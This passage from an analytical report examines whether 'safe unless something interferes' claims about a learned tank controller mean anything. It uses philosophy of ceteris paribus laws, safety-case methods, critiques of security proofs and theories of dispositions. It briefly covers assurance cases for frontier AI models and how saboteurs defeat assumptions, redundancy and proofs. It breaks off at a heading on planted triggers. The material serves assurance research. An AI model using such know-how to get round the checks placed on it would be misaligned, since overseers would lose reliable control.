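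The Stanford Encyclopedia notes one way in which Woodward's account may be too lenient for an engineer. Surgery or drugs could stop people from acting in their own interest, but economists ignore this because it rarely happens to people in markets. That is reasonable for economists, since nobody is creating these conditions to prove them wrong. But a saboteur may look for the rare condition that the operators ignored.

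### What normally happens

Other accounts read "other things being equal" as "normally". Schurz argues that "birds can normally fly" implies that most birds can fly, which people can check by looking at birds. He says such claims are reliable in the life sciences because living things regulate themselves to stay in certain states, and those that usually failed to would not have survived. He extends the argument to the products of culture, with examples such as the claim that turning the ignition key normally starts the car.

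This reading gives the claim content, because "The tank normally stays below 10 m" is false if the tank is usually too full, whatever the reason. But "most" is a very low standard. A tank that overflows on one day a month stays below 10 m on about 97% of days, and nobody would call it safe. The argument from selection also gives little support to a new learned controller. Training selects for success only in the conditions that arose during training, whereas birds have been flying in real weather for a very long time.

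A supplier could combine this reading with Pietroski and Rey's by claiming that the tank overflows on fewer than one day in 10,000 and that every overflow has an independent explanation. The rate rules out the controller that never pumps, at least where it rains. The supplier also can't dismiss the remaining overflows as bad luck, because each one must have an independent explanation.

Establishing the rate takes a lot of evidence, though. If days are independent and conditions stay the same, it takes about 30,000 days without an overflow to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000 days. That is 82 years for one tank, or a month for a thousand identical tanks.

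### Knowing interference without looking at the tank

*Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* (Lange, 2002) offers the most direct defence of open-ended clauses. Lange argues that a clause has a definite meaning if people share an understanding of what counts as a disturbing factor, even if they can't list every factor. Typically they know some standard examples and can explain why a new case is or isn't like them.

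His main example is the chemical law that a compound always contains its elements in the same proportions by mass. Ruby is an exception because chromium atoms randomly replace some of its aluminium atoms. Long-chain molecules such as polyoxyethylene are also exceptions because their chains vary in length. A chemist who understands these two cases can see why DNA is an exception too. It varies in length, and some of its parts can replace others, although it is neither quite like ruby nor strictly a polymer.

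Lange contrasts this with a runner who says, "I can run a four-minute mile, ceteris paribus." The runner fails, and explains that the clause covers muddy tracks, injured legs and things like that. The runner then fails on a good track with healthy legs, and says that a race on the third Sunday in March is relevantly similar to those conditions. This second excuse makes clear that the clause never meant anything.

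Unlike the runner, the chemist can decide whether a factor counts without first finding out whether the law held. This suggests a test for the tank. Before the system goes into service, its supplier and buyer could each review the same incidents, with the outcomes hidden, and mark those that count as interference. They would probably agree that a bent pipe counts and that an inflow of 0.9 m doesn't, since the pump is there to handle it. They might disagree about a technician who sprays the gauge while cleaning it. If they agree on nearly everything, the open-ended clause has content. If they don't, it is better to learn that before the system is in use than after an overflow.

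Earman and Roberts worry that shared understanding can shift. Astrologers say that only qualified practitioners know when the influence of the stars applies, and a scientific community could likewise quietly change what counts as interference to fit new data. They think the only protection is to state the law explicitly before anyone tests it. Lange replies that explicit wording gives no guarantee. Chemists who had written "unless the compound is a polymer" could still insist, wrongly, that DNA had been a polymer all along. Whether or not the exceptions are written out, other people have to object to such changes and give reasons.

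Lange is right about wording, but his defence of open-ended exceptions suits scientific communities better than suppliers. Chemists can correct each other, and few of them lose money if ruby turns out to be an exception. A supplier often has a large stake in what counts as an exception, and may be the only party that understands the controller. The buyer needs a way to hold the supplier to the claim, and an agreed list of examples would help.

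Scientists also limit the excuses they accept, which Lange's runner does not. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers suspected interference from an unknown planet, and then found Neptune. But Hempel adds that scientists cannot routinely blame failures on unspecified interference, because their theories would then predict nothing. In normal periods they consider only the kinds of factor that accepted theories include. They look for magnetic forces and friction but not for telekinesis, because no theory gives them a way to check for it.

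Even so, scientists don't always find the cause of an exception. Robert Millikan claimed that every electric charge is a multiple of one smallest charge, but Felix Ehrenhaft kept measuring smaller ones. Millikan suggested dust on the oil drops, evaporation and weak batteries as causes. Ehrenhaft took great care to exclude such factors and still got his results, which nobody ever fully explained. Millikan's view prevailed because it succeeded in many other applications and others generally couldn't reproduce Ehrenhaft's results. A supplier with one reservoir has no similar set of other successes to support its claim.

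Earman and Roberts conclude that a ceteris paribus law belongs to a "work in progress". Someone has noticed that a generalisation is mostly reliable in circumstances they can't yet define, and hopes there is a precise version close to it. On this view, "unless something interferes" is acceptable in a draft, but its value depends on the work that follows.

### Recording the doubts

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Many safety cases now record defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step in the argument. Engineers must answer each defeater or accept it as a remaining risk. The list stays open, like an indefinite exception clause, but people fill it in before anything goes wrong, so nobody can later count a factor as interference merely because the system failed.

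John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, developed a method called eliminative argumentation. Its central idea is that confidence in a claim should grow as people eliminate reasons to doubt it, not as they collect more evidence in its favour. A thousand dry days add little confidence in a pump. The method looks for three kinds of defeater:

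- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust a piece of evidence.
- An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim might be false even if the evidence is sound.

Suppose that the engineers want to show that the tank's gauge is never wrong by more than 1 m. Their evidence is five years of monthly inspections, in which the error was never more than 0.4 m. They record four doubts:

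| Doubt | Kind | What the engineers find | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator says the gauge read 2 m low in icy weather | rebutting | The operator had misread the display; rod measurements that day show an error of 0.3 m | eliminated |
| The inspectors' measuring rod may be inaccurate | undermining | A surveyor checks the rod, which is accurate to 1 cm | eliminated |
| The gauge may drift between inspections | undercutting | A second rod, read daily for a year, shows no error above 0.5 m | eliminated |
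| The gauge may be less accurate when the tank is nearly full | undercutting | Every inspection and daily reading took place with the water below 6 m | open |

In the method's notation, this result is 3|4, meaning that the engineers have eliminated three of the four doubts. This is a count, not 75% confidence, and the remaining doubt may matter more than the other three together. Suppose that the engineers now fill the tank to 9 m under supervision and the gauge reads 7.6 m, because a pipe bends as the water rises. The error is 1.4 m, so the claim is false despite five years of good inspections, which provided no evidence about the only levels that mattered. The tank's bound of 9 + e rises to 10.4 m.

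The count can also discourage teams from looking for doubts. A team that thinks of a fifth doubt moves from 3|4 to 3|5, although its tank is no worse. A lazier team that thought of two easy doubts and eliminated both can report 2|2. Reviewers therefore have to judge how hard the team looked for doubts, and it helps if some of the people looking do not work for the supplier.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 sets a more demanding goal, which is that the justification for a safety claim should be indefeasible. This means that the people who wrote it have searched thoroughly enough to be confident that no new information would change the decision. As far as possible, each step should be a deduction, with a side-claim that justifies it. The step from the inspections to the gauge's accuracy would need the side-claim that the inspections covered every level the water can reach.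 Anyone who tried to write that down would have noticed the problem before filling the tank. Remaining doubts are stated as residual risks, which somebody has to judge acceptable. Refuted defeaters can stay in the record so that a later reviewer with the same worry can find the answer.

Indefeasibility brings back Canfield and Lehrer's regress, since "no new information would change the decision" is itself an open-ended claim. Bloomfield and Rushby respond by asking for a diligent search and a reasoned judgement about when to stop, rather than a proof that the list is complete. This makes the claim easier to assess than "unless something interferes", because reviewers can examine the search.

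Researchers have begun to apply these methods to advanced AI systems. Barrett, Fox, Krook and colleagues (2025) used Assurance 2.0 in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* to examine an argument that an AI model is not capable enough to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. They found it difficult to express confidence in the argument as a number, although the attempt helped improve it. They also proposed a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first. This is needed because a large AI model raises far more doubts than a gauge does, and some of them, such as whether the tests brought out everything the model can do, are very hard to eliminate.

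Bloomfield and Rushby themselves recommend Assurance 2.0 for AI in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), but are concerned that developers draw the boundaries of the system too narrowly. For example, if the tank's safety case covers only the gauge, the pump and the network, developers can eliminate every doubt they record about those parts without ever asking what happens upstream when the water falls below 2 m.

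## The view that conditional claims say little once someone is attacking

On the most sceptical of the five views, a claim of the form "if the assumptions hold, the system is safe" is worth little once somebody is trying to do harm. Engineers who write a safety case can record only the doubts that they or their reviewers think of. An attacker looks for problems they missed, or takes an assumption that everyone had good reason to accept and makes it false. The arguments for this view come mostly from computer security researchers, who don't hold it without qualification and also wrote some of the best replies to it.

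### When an assumption depends on an attacker

Let A mean that the tank's assumptions hold for the next year, and G that the level stays below 10 m. The probability of safety has two parts:

P(G) = P(G | A) × P(A) + P(G | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given". The last product can't be negative, so

P(G) ≥ P(G | A) × P(A).

With a proof, P(G | A) is 1. Suppose only the gauge's accuracy is in doubt, and its chance of a serious fault is 0.1% a year, based on records for similar gauges. The level in the tank then has at least a 99.9% chance of staying below 10 m for the year. The true figure is probably higher, because many faults will occur when the tank is half empty. If 19 faults in 20 do no harm, it is 99.995%.

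An attacker undermines both parts of the calculation. Maintenance records no longer provide an estimate of P(A), because it depends on whether a particular person decides to tamper with the gauge. If that person wants to and can do so at will, P(A) is zero, and the inequality guarantees only that the probability of safety is at least zero. Faults also stop being harmless, since a saboteur will wait for a wet week when the tank is nearly full.

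Backup parts also protect much less against an attacker. If three gauges fail independently, each with a 0.1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least two fail in the same year is about three in a million. That figure doesn't apply to an attacker who can access all three with one stolen password.

Attackers have limits, though. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that adapting to a defence usually uses up some of an attacker's resources. He adds that probabilities are very useful once analysts assume realistic limits on attackers' knowledge and money. He had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online shop for fifteen years without incident. The owner of a tank could therefore estimate separately how likely someone is to try an attack and how likely an attempt is to succeed. Hiring a team to try to break into the pumping station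 can provide evidence about the chance of success.

The chance that someone tries is harder to estimate, because it can change suddenly. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, argues that a system may look secure only because nobody has had a reason to attack it. For several years, hackers removed Apple's restrictions within a few weeks of each new iPhone's release, despite the company's inventive defences, because there was a large market for the results.

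Böhme suggests that a standing reward for reporting flaws can serve as an economic guarantee. If an owner offers $50,000 to anyone who can shift the gauge by more than a metre, and nobody claims it, that is some evidence that shifting the gauge that far costs more than $50,000. This guarantee is easier to check than P(A), but the unclaimed reward is evidence only about people who would rather collect the money than cause a flood.

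### What a proof is about

Li and colleagues' formula separates the guarantee about the model from the assumption that connects it to the real system. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, conclude from this separation that nobody can rigorously prove a real system invulnerable to attack. Deduction only brings out what the premises contain. People can find out whether a particular tank satisfies those premises only by observation, which is fallible. The conclusion about the tank can therefore be no more certain than the observations, however rigorous the proof.

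Supporters of formal methods sometimes argue that proof is better than testing because no experiment can show that an attack is impossible. The cryptographer Hugo Krawczyk made this argument for encryption. Herley and van Oorschot agree about experiments but reply that formal reasoning can't show this for a real system either.

They also warn against conclusions that only look like deductions about the world. The claim that a 128-bit key is more secure than a 64-bit key is true by definition if "more secure" just means "longer". If it means that fewer people will suffer break-ins, its truth depends on what attackers do, and key length makes no difference against an attacker who steals the key. In the same way, three gauges are no safer than one against a saboteur who cuts the power to the pump.

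Cryptographers have decades of experience with how security proofs fare against real attackers. A typical proof shows that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe to be very hard, such as factoring large numbers. This claim is conditional because it assumes that the problem is hard and that the attacker uses only the kinds of access that the model allows. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, review many cases in which such claims went wrong.

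One example is Bluetooth, the standard for short-range wireless connections. Two devices agree on a secret key by sending each other points on a curve. Both then calculate a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the two displays match. Lindell published a proof in 2009 that this procedure was secure, but Biham and Neumann broke the procedure nine years later. Their attacker sits between the devices and replaces the y-coordinates of both points with zero. The displays still match because the six digits don't depend on the y-coordinates. One time in four, both devices end up with the key zero, which the attacker knows.

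Lindell's proof covered a procedure that treated each point as a single object and used all of it to calculate the six digits. The devices used a slightly different procedure, and the attack exploited the difference. Under the procedure in the proof, the owner would almost certainly have noticed the attack.

Koblitz and Menezes also criticise theorems that closely resemble interference budgets. Some attackers learn about a secret key from side channels, such as a device's timing or power use. "Leakage resilience" theorems guarantee security if the attacker learns no more than a certain share of the key, such as half. They ask how anyone could be sure that every attack will stay within that limit, since leakage depends on how the device is built and how close the attacker can get. Protocols designed to tolerate leakage are also likely to be more complicated, which gives attackers more to exploit.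 The doubt about the limit is a stronger objection to a certified radius than to a count of gauges, because an inspector can check the count.

A guarantee can be empty even when all its assumptions hold. Koblitz and Menezes put practical numbers into the published theorem for one method of generating random-looking bits. They found that the theorem guaranteed security only against an attacker whose computing time was less than a huge negative number.

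Koblitz and Menezes object mainly to how researchers advertise these results. Most people take "proof" to mean complete certainty, and many assume that they needn't check something so technical. Victor Shoup once wrote that a security proof leaves attackers only "a full-frontal attack on the underlying hard problem". Koblitz and Menezes reply that this has repeatedly turned out to be wrong. They would prefer the word "argument", which invites questions.

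They list ten important proofs that turned out to contain errors, seven of which first appeared in the proceedings of two leading conferences. The list shows that publication at a good conference is weak evidence that a proof is correct. It can't show how often proofs fail, because it leaves out the proofs that have held up.

### Nine obstacles to a reliable claim

Böhme offers a general theory of why claims about software security remain unreliable. He describes nine challenges in three groups. The first two rows of the table concern the properties a secure system should have, the next four concern reasoning about those properties, and the last three are sociotechnical, meaning they involve people and institutions as well as machines. This report adds the tank examples.

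| Challenge | Example from software | Possible counterpart at the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows every property that matters | An Android tool for cropping pictures left the hidden part in the file | The designers think only of overflow, and an attacker drains a hospital's water supply |
| A precise rule misses part of what people wanted | A list of forbidden operations leaves out one that an attacker can use | The rule limits the average level, and waves go over the wall |
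| Assumptions can be false | Researchers exploited all nine of the assumptions they found behind two processor designs with security proofs | A saboteur bends the gauge pipe |
| A model leaves out detail | A common implementation of SHA-3, a respected method of computing short fingerprints of data, had a memory error that let attackers bypass its security | The model has a single water level, but wind tilts the real surface |
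| Tests cover only some cases | Years of automated testing missed a division by zero in a program that detects intruders | No test includes a frozen gauge |
| Some questions have no general method of solution | No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behaviour | A tool can't establish whether a complicated control program ever stops responding |
| Trust has to stop somewhere | A compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, can secretly add a flaw | The program that checked the proof has a bug |
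| People want other things besides security | Switching off a feature that makes web pages faster could have stopped half of the Chrome attacks seen in use | Operators raise the shutdown probes to avoid false alarms |
| Security depends on incentives | A large market rewarded people who broke into iPhones | Nobody attacks the tank until a dispute over water begins |

Böhme also applies the theory to systems with unusually strong proofs, including seL4, a verified operating-system core whose confidentiality guarantee failed against the Spectre attack.

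Some of the nine matter less for a small controller than for a web browser. The result about algorithms, for example, rules out a method that works for every program, but it doesn't prevent designers from proving something about one controller, especially if they choose a simple one. Böhme himself says that such theoretical limits have never stopped progress in practice.

He concludes that people must assume any sufficiently large software system has exploitable flaws. This is sensible advice, but it is hard to see what could disprove the assumption, because a system with no known flaws may have undiscovered ones.

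### Claims that no observation could refute

Herley's argument begins with the idea of an untestable set. Let Y be the set of systems that will never have a bad outcome, such as an overflow. If a tank overflows, we learn that it is not in Y. But we can never observe that a tank is in Y, because it may still overflow later.

Now let X be the set of systems that have a certain protective measure, such as three gauges.

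- "The measure is necessary" means that every system in Y has it, or Y ⊆ X. To refute this, someone would have to find a system that is in Y and lacks the measure. Nobody can observe that a system is in Y, so no observation can refute the claim.
- "The measure is sufficient" means that every system with the measure is in Y, or X ⊆ Y. A single system that has the measure and still fails refutes the claim.

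The same evidence can support both claims, so someone who has seen a measure work can call it necessary without any risk of being refuted. Herley thinks this is why security advice accumulates. New attacks give people reasons to add measures, but nothing they observe can show that a measure is unnecessary. He cites a calculation that remembering 100 random passwords, one for each account, would be equivalent to memorising the first 1,362 places of pi.

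The argument works only if the claim sets no deadline. "Every tank with a single gauge will overflow by 2036" can be refuted, because people can wait until 2036 and check.

Herley finds a similar asymmetry in assumptions about attackers. If designers assume that nobody can corrupt two gauges, a successful attack on two will show that they were wrong, but no number of years without such an attack can disprove the assumption that somebody can. The sceptics' premise that an attacker can falsify an assumption at will also can't be disproved by an absence of attacks, so they should demonstrate the attack wherever they can.

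Herley's argument supports wording safety claims as definite conditionals. For example, "The tank stays below 10 m if the gauge errs by at most 1 m" gives a sufficient condition. Herley and van Oorschot likewise observe that if something should never happen under assumptions A, B and C, one case of it happening under them refutes the claim.

"Safe unless attacked" cannot be refuted if the supplier treats every overflow as proof of an attack. Herley and van Oorschot compare such claims to "no true Scotsman puts sugar in his porridge", which nobody can refute while "true" is left undefined. Pietroski and Rey's demand for an independent explanation would rule out the crudest version of this excuse. Herley also warns that conditions such as "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" are so elastic that nobody can show they have been met.

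| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Three gauges are necessary for safety | Nothing |
| The tank is safe unless attacked, and any overflow counts as an attack | Nothing |
| The tank stays below 10 m if the gauge errs by at most 1 m and the other listed assumptions hold | An overflow while all of them held |
| The tank stays below 10 m even if an attacker controls one gauge in three, provided that the other listed assumptions hold | An overflow with at most one corrupted gauge while the others held |

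In practice, even a definite claim can be hard to refute because, as Herley and van Oorschot note, every observation rests on its own assumptions, such as that the equipment works. If a measuring rod shows that the gauge was accurate during an overflow, the supplier can say the rod was faulty.

A claim can also be refutable without being useful. Suppose a saboteur floods the tank every spring by making the gauge read 3 m low. The third claim in the table remains true through every flood, but only because its condition isn't met, so it doesn't help the people below the tank. Herley's argument offers neither the sceptics nor the supplier an answer to this problem.

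### What a proof still does for the defenders

The proof does make the saboteur's job harder. Without it, the network might have a hidden weakness, such as switching the pump off at a reading of exactly 9.37 m. A saboteur who found it could flood the tank by shifting the gauge a few centimetres at a time. The proof rules out every attack of this kind. As long as the other assumptions hold, the saboteur has to shift the gauge by more than a metre, which a second gauge or an alert operator is much more likely to catch.

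Herley and van Oorschot write that a formal guarantee "concentrates doubt on the assumptions". Their example is Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a common way for two computers to agree on a secret key. Its security rests on a few well-understood assumptions. After reports that the US National Security Agency had broken some encrypted traffic, this short list helped researchers work out where the weakness might lie.

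Koblitz and Menezes agree that proofs rule out some kinds of attack, so that testers can concentrate on others. They add Brian Snow's caution that attackers can also read the theorem and learn which attacks would waste their time. A saboteur who reads the tank's proof will attack the gauge instead of the network. Keeping the theorem secret is a poor remedy, because determined attackers may discover the weak point anyway. Böhme cites Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should be secure even if everything about it is public. Defenders gain more from publication if they use the theorem to decide what to protect.

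### Revising a claim after each successful attack

Böhme responds to his own theory by treating a proof as one step in a longer process. He takes the idea from Karl Popper, who held that scientific theories improve when people refute them, and Imre Lakatos, who argued that even mathematical theorems develop through counterexamples. Böhme's procedure for verified software, which he calls meta-verification, tracks the system, the assumptions, the required properties and the framework used for the proof.

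1. Prove that the system has the required properties under the assumptions, changing any of the four until the proof succeeds.
2. Attack the real system.
3. If an attack works, find out which of the assumptions, properties or rules of the framework failed to allow for it. Correct them so that the old system would now fail verification.
4. Repair the system, prove it again and return to step 2. Stop when nobody can find another attack.

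Suppose a test team cuts the cable to the tank's gauge while the display shows 7 m. The control box keeps using the old reading, so the pump stays off and the water rises. The assumption that the reading is within 1 m of the true level is then false.

Böhme asks for a repair that covers the most general version of the attack, which here is any out-of-date reading. Adding "nobody cuts the cable" to the contract would only excuse the failure. The designers instead attach a time to each reading and run the pump at full rate whenever a new one fails to arrive. The assumption becomes "every reading with the current time is within 1 m of the true level". The original proof still works, because the level can't rise while the pump runs at full rate.

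Next, the team sends false readings with correct timestamps. The designers respond by having the gauge sign each reading with a secret key, and the contract now assumes that the key stays secret and that nobody tampers with the gauge itself. The contract will always need some assumptions, but an attacker now has to do something harder than cutting a cable to break them.

The history of TLS, which encrypts traffic between browsers and websites, shows how this can go in practice. Koblitz and Menezes describe a series of proofs and attacks:

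- In 2001 Krawczyk proved that the way TLS combined encryption with message checks was secure. His model left out padding, the extra material added to a message before encryption.
- In 2003 researchers showed how to recover parts of messages by observing how a server rejected incorrect padding.
- In 2006 a new version removed most of the difference in timing that revealed the reason for a rejection.
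- In 2011 researchers proved that version secure, provided that servers gave no sign of why they rejected a message.
- In 2013 another attack used the small timing difference that remained.
- In 2018 the designers required a different method of encryption.

Koblitz and Menezes present this as a case of proofs failing to protect real systems. It also looks much like Böhme's procedure, carried out slowly and without a plan. The designers' 2006 repair reduced the leak without removing it, and attackers later exploited what remained, which shows why Böhme wants each correction to be as general as possible.

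Like any search for flaws, his procedure stops when nobody can find another attack, which doesn't mean that none exists. It also works best where failures do little harm and are easy to fix. Software companies can let thousands of people attack a copy of a program and then send out a repair. If repairing a learned controller involves retraining, the network's weights change and the designers have to verify it again. The owner of a large reservoir can't let anyone flood it as a test, so the testers would have to use a small-scale tank or a simulation, then show that an attack that fails there would also fail at the reservoir.

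## Whether the system's own actions count as interference

Suppose the tank's network runs the pump at full rate at every reading of 8 m or more, except at exactly 9.37 m, when it switches the pump off. One wet day the gauge shows 9.37 m, the pump stops and the tank overflows. The gauge and the inflow were within their limits, and nobody had touched the control box. The supplier had claimed that the controller keeps the water below 10 m "unless something interferes", and argues that a quirk interfered with an otherwise sound controller. The owner answers that the quirk is part of the controller, so the claim was false from the day of delivery.

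In its broad sense, "interference" includes a system's own acts, but an exception clause need not excuse everything the word covers, so the word alone doesn't settle the question. Engineers who refuse to let a controller make its own assumptions false would agree with the owner. Philosophers have argued for about twenty years over a similar question about glasses, poisons and forgetful people. They don't write about controllers, so the applications to the tank are this report's own.

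### Finks and masks

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain stimulus. Fragility, for example, is the disposition to break when struck. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, because fragility concerns what the glass would do if struck. Likewise, the claim "the network pumps when the water is high" covers readings that the network has never received.

David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), begins with the simple conditional analysis, which he says everyone used to accept:

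x has the disposition, at time t, to respond to stimulus s with r if and only if x would give r if it underwent s at t.

Lewis thinks that the philosopher C. B. Martin refuted this, because something can come between the stimulus and the response. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird illustrate the two ways this can happen with a fire disposed to burn the house down if it gets too hot.

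- A fink removes the disposition when the stimulus arrives. A heat detector sets off a sprinkler, which douses the fire before it can spread.
- A mask, or antidote, leaves the disposition in place but blocks its effect. The detector drops steel plates around the fireplace, and the fire burns as fiercely as before but can't get out.

With either device the house would not burn down, so the simple analysis implies that the fire was never disposed to burn it down.

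Lewis notes that a fast circuit breaker is an everyday example of a fink. A live wire is disposed to electrocute anyone who touches it, and the breaker removes that disposition when someone does. The breaker doesn't have to act instantly, because electrocution takes time and the breaker can stop it partway.

Lewis's own example is a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass and watches over it, ready to change its structure by a spell the moment anything strikes it. The glass is an exact duplicate of others from the same production line, and those are fragile. Lewis holds that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions, so the protected glass is fragile too, although it would not break. His revised analysis therefore relies on intrinsic properties, which a thing has in itself, whatever its surroundings:

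x has the disposition at t if and only if x then has an intrinsic property B such that, if x underwent s and kept B for long enough, s and B would together cause x to give r, with no other intrinsic property of x needed to complete the cause.

For the glass, B is its molecular structure. The spell would remove B, but Lewis considers what would happen if B stayed, in which case the glass would break. He holds only B fixed because a glass whose whole inner state stayed the same couldn't bend or crack, and so couldn't break.

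A glass in packing material keeps its structure when it falls but doesn't break, because the packing masks its fragility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) counts such masks as a problem even for the revised analysis. Schlosser, in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, agrees and proposes a repair. Lewis suspects the issue is only a matter of book-keeping. One person says that a poison is disposed to kill and that an antidote masks this, while another says that it is disposed to kill anyone who takes it without the antidote. The second style is better for a safety claim because it includes the antidote in the stated conditions.

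### When the interference comes from inside

The sprinkler, the steel plates and the sorcerer are all outside the thing they interfere with, but the quirk at 9.37 m is inside the network. Sungho Choi, Toby Handfield and Alexander Bird hold that if a thing's own nature blocks a response, the thing lacks the disposition to respond that way. Randolph Clarke, Michael Fara and Anthony Everett hold that it can still have the disposition.

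Handfield and Bird developed their argument in response to Martin and John Heil, who had proposed that people who make mistakes in addition still follow the rule for addition, because they have a disposition to give the right answers and something finks or masks it. Handfield and Bird reply that some causes of these mistakes, such as a poor memory, are inside the person, although others, such as a loud noise, may be outside.

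Suppose the sorcerer enchants the glass in advance, giving it a built-in property that would change its structure at the first blow. It seems natural to say that this glass is no longer fragile. Masks seem to work the same way. Joon can't digest the lactose in milk, so he adds the enzyme lactase to his drink to avoid discomfort. He is still lactose intolerant, and the added enzyme masks it. Jim's body makes its own lactase, and nobody would call him lactose intolerant with a built-in mask.

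In Fara's counterexample, someone who gets a stomach ache from lemons first drinks some milk, which protects the stomach for a while. Fara thinks this person is still disposed to get a stomach ache from lemons, even with the milk inside them. Handfield and Bird doubt that the milk is an intrinsic feature of the person, since a man sitting in an office isn't an intrinsic feature of the office. But they can grant the point, because Fara concedes that an operation with a lasting effect on digestion would remove the disposition. They then need to change their conclusion only slightly, to say that a thing lacks a disposition if it has an interfering property that is both intrinsic and relatively permanent. A drunk person may still be disposed to add correctly, but a person with a permanently poor memory isn't disposed to correctly add sums that are too long to remember.

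Handfield argues in *Unfinkable dispositions* that calling something fragile is a judgement about its overall intrinsic state, which includes any built-in safeguard. On this account, the idea of an "intrinsic fink" is confused, because adding such a safeguard just changes the thing into something that isn't fragile.

Lewis himself left room for the opposite answer. Under his revised analysis, one property can dispose a glass to break while another disposes it not to. Handfield and Bird reply that this creates what they call the privileging problem. Suppose Saul adds 189 and 277 and gets 456 instead of 466 because his poor memory makes him forget to carry. If he has dispositions both to answer 466 and to answer 456, he seems to follow both the rule for addition and some deviant rule. We then have to explain why only one of these dispositions counts as his rule.

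One reply is that a part of Saul is disposed to follow the correct rule, just as a pocket calculator's processor can add any digits it receives, even though the display and memory limit the size of the sums. Handfield and Bird answer that the choice of part also needs a justification. The processor and memory together would give a different result, so the reply must explain why the processor alone determines what the calculator is disposed to do. They don't claim that no explanation exists, only that nobody had yet given one.

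### The case for built-in interference

Clarke imagines a strong man who acquires an inner condition that saps his strength whenever he touches something heavy. Until he touches it, he has the same kind of muscles that make other people strong. If a nearby sorcerer had the same effect on him, everyone would agree that the man was strong, and it may seem arbitrary to judge differently because the cause is inside him.

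Ashwell argues in *Superficial dispositionalism* (2010) that anyone who accepts finks and masks at all should accept intrinsic ones. Her example is a poisonous berry with an indigestible skin. People can safely swallow it whole, but it seems wrong to say that peeling the berry makes it poisonous, because peeling only exposes poison that was already there.

Choi objects that this reasoning has implausible consequences. If built-in masks are possible, aluminium seems to be disposed to rust and birds seem to be disposed to fall out of the sky. Aluminium has the kind of structure that disposes metals to rust, but a layer of oxide quickly forms on it and stops the process. A healthy bird has weight, which would make it fall if it couldn't fly. Clarke replies that the cases needn't all get the same verdict, but Choi wants a principle that separates them. Tugby (2016), in *On the Reality of Intrinsically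 Finkable Dispositions*, proposes a new test for intrinsically finkable dispositions and argues that Choi's examples cause no difficulty given this test.

Kittle proposes another principle in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* (2015), and thinks that a stimulus and a response aren't enough to identify a disposition. A metal rod may break when dropped at 10 to 20 kelvin but not when dropped in a kitchen, so it has one disposition for extreme cold and another for household temperatures. Dispositions also differ in how reliably the response has to follow. A bad-tempered man may lose his temper only half the time when provoked. Kittle suggests that attributing two opposing dispositions to the same thing is absurd if both are highly reliable and their circumstances are the same or one set falls within the other. This rules out the falling bird. It allows Clarke's example of himself as a boy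 who could run with a football all the way to the goal but was also liable to drop it, because people apply both descriptions to players who do these things only some of the time.

The quirky network exposes a problem with Kittle's rule. Suppose the gauge displays hundredths of a metre, so there are 201 possible readings from 8.00 m to 10.00 m. The network pumps at 200 of them, or 99.5%, and always stops at the other one. Both tendencies are highly reliable, and the circumstances of one fall within those of the other, yet the network can have both without contradiction. The rule needs to account for the size of the smaller set of circumstances. That change wouldn't help the supplier much, because an attacker can wait for the one reading at which the network stops, or create it.

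Interference can also be partial. In *On dispositional masks*, Turyn counts something as a mask if it makes a response less likely or weaker, as when bubble wrap lets a glass crack but not shatter. Choi argues that apparent cases of built-in interference are often just dispositions that work with a certain probability, like a coin's disposition to land heads half the time. Turyn accepts this for the boy with the football but thinks drunkenness is better described as an inner state that interferes with a person's abilities.

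The philosophers haven't agreed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists an unpublished manuscript by Bird among the criticisms of the view he and Handfield defended, so he may have changed his mind.

### The quirk at 9.37 m

Three faults that all stop the pump at 9.37 m show where the two sides would disagree about the tank:

| What stops the pump | Choi, Handfield and Bird | Clarke and Ashwell |
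|---|---|---|
| A relay outside the control box cuts the signal | The network is disposed to pump, and the relay masks it | The same |
| A corrupted value in the network's memory, which a restart clears | They could grant that the network is still disposed to pump | The network can still be disposed to pump |
| The network's fixed weights | The network isn't disposed to pump at that reading | The network can still be disposed to pump |

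The supplier's argument concerns the last row, and it is weakest there. The weights stay the same until somebody retrains the network, so the quirk is about as permanent and intrinsic as a property can be. Fara's concession would probably put him on the owner's side here. A supplier who says the network "really" pumps and the quirk is a disturbance also has to solve the privileging problem, because the same weights produce both the pumping and the quirk. Engineers can seldom separate a network's weights into a sound part and a disturbing part, whereas with a calculator they can at least point to the processor.

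The owner can avoid the philosophical argument, however, by relying on a definite claim. "The network pumps at full rate at every reading of 8 m or more" is false if the network stops at 9.37 m, whatever dispositions anyone attributes to it. The argument affects only claims that have an open-ended exception or use words such as "tends to" and "is designed to".

Clarke's side is more useful for diagnosis. Choi imagines that every grain of rice contains a poison mixed with its antidote. Dinner guests only want to know whether the rice is safe to eat, but a manufacturer who plans to process it needs to know about the poison, because processing might remove the antidote. In the same way, retraining a network could remove a habit that had been suppressing a dangerous one. An engineer who knows only that the original network behaved safely would have no warning of this.

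The owner and supplier also need to agree on what "the controller" includes. Handfield and Bird consider a pile of uranium large enough to melt down, with a fail-safe mechanism that drops boron rods into it when radiation rises. The uranium alone is disposed to melt down, but the system of uranium, rods and mechanism is not, as long as the mechanism works. Similarly, the quirky network alone is unsafe, but it becomes part of a safe system if a float switch forces the pump on at 8 m whatever the network commands. The supplier can truthfully call that system safe if it names the float switch in the claim and the switch is on site.

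### A trigger that an outsider planted

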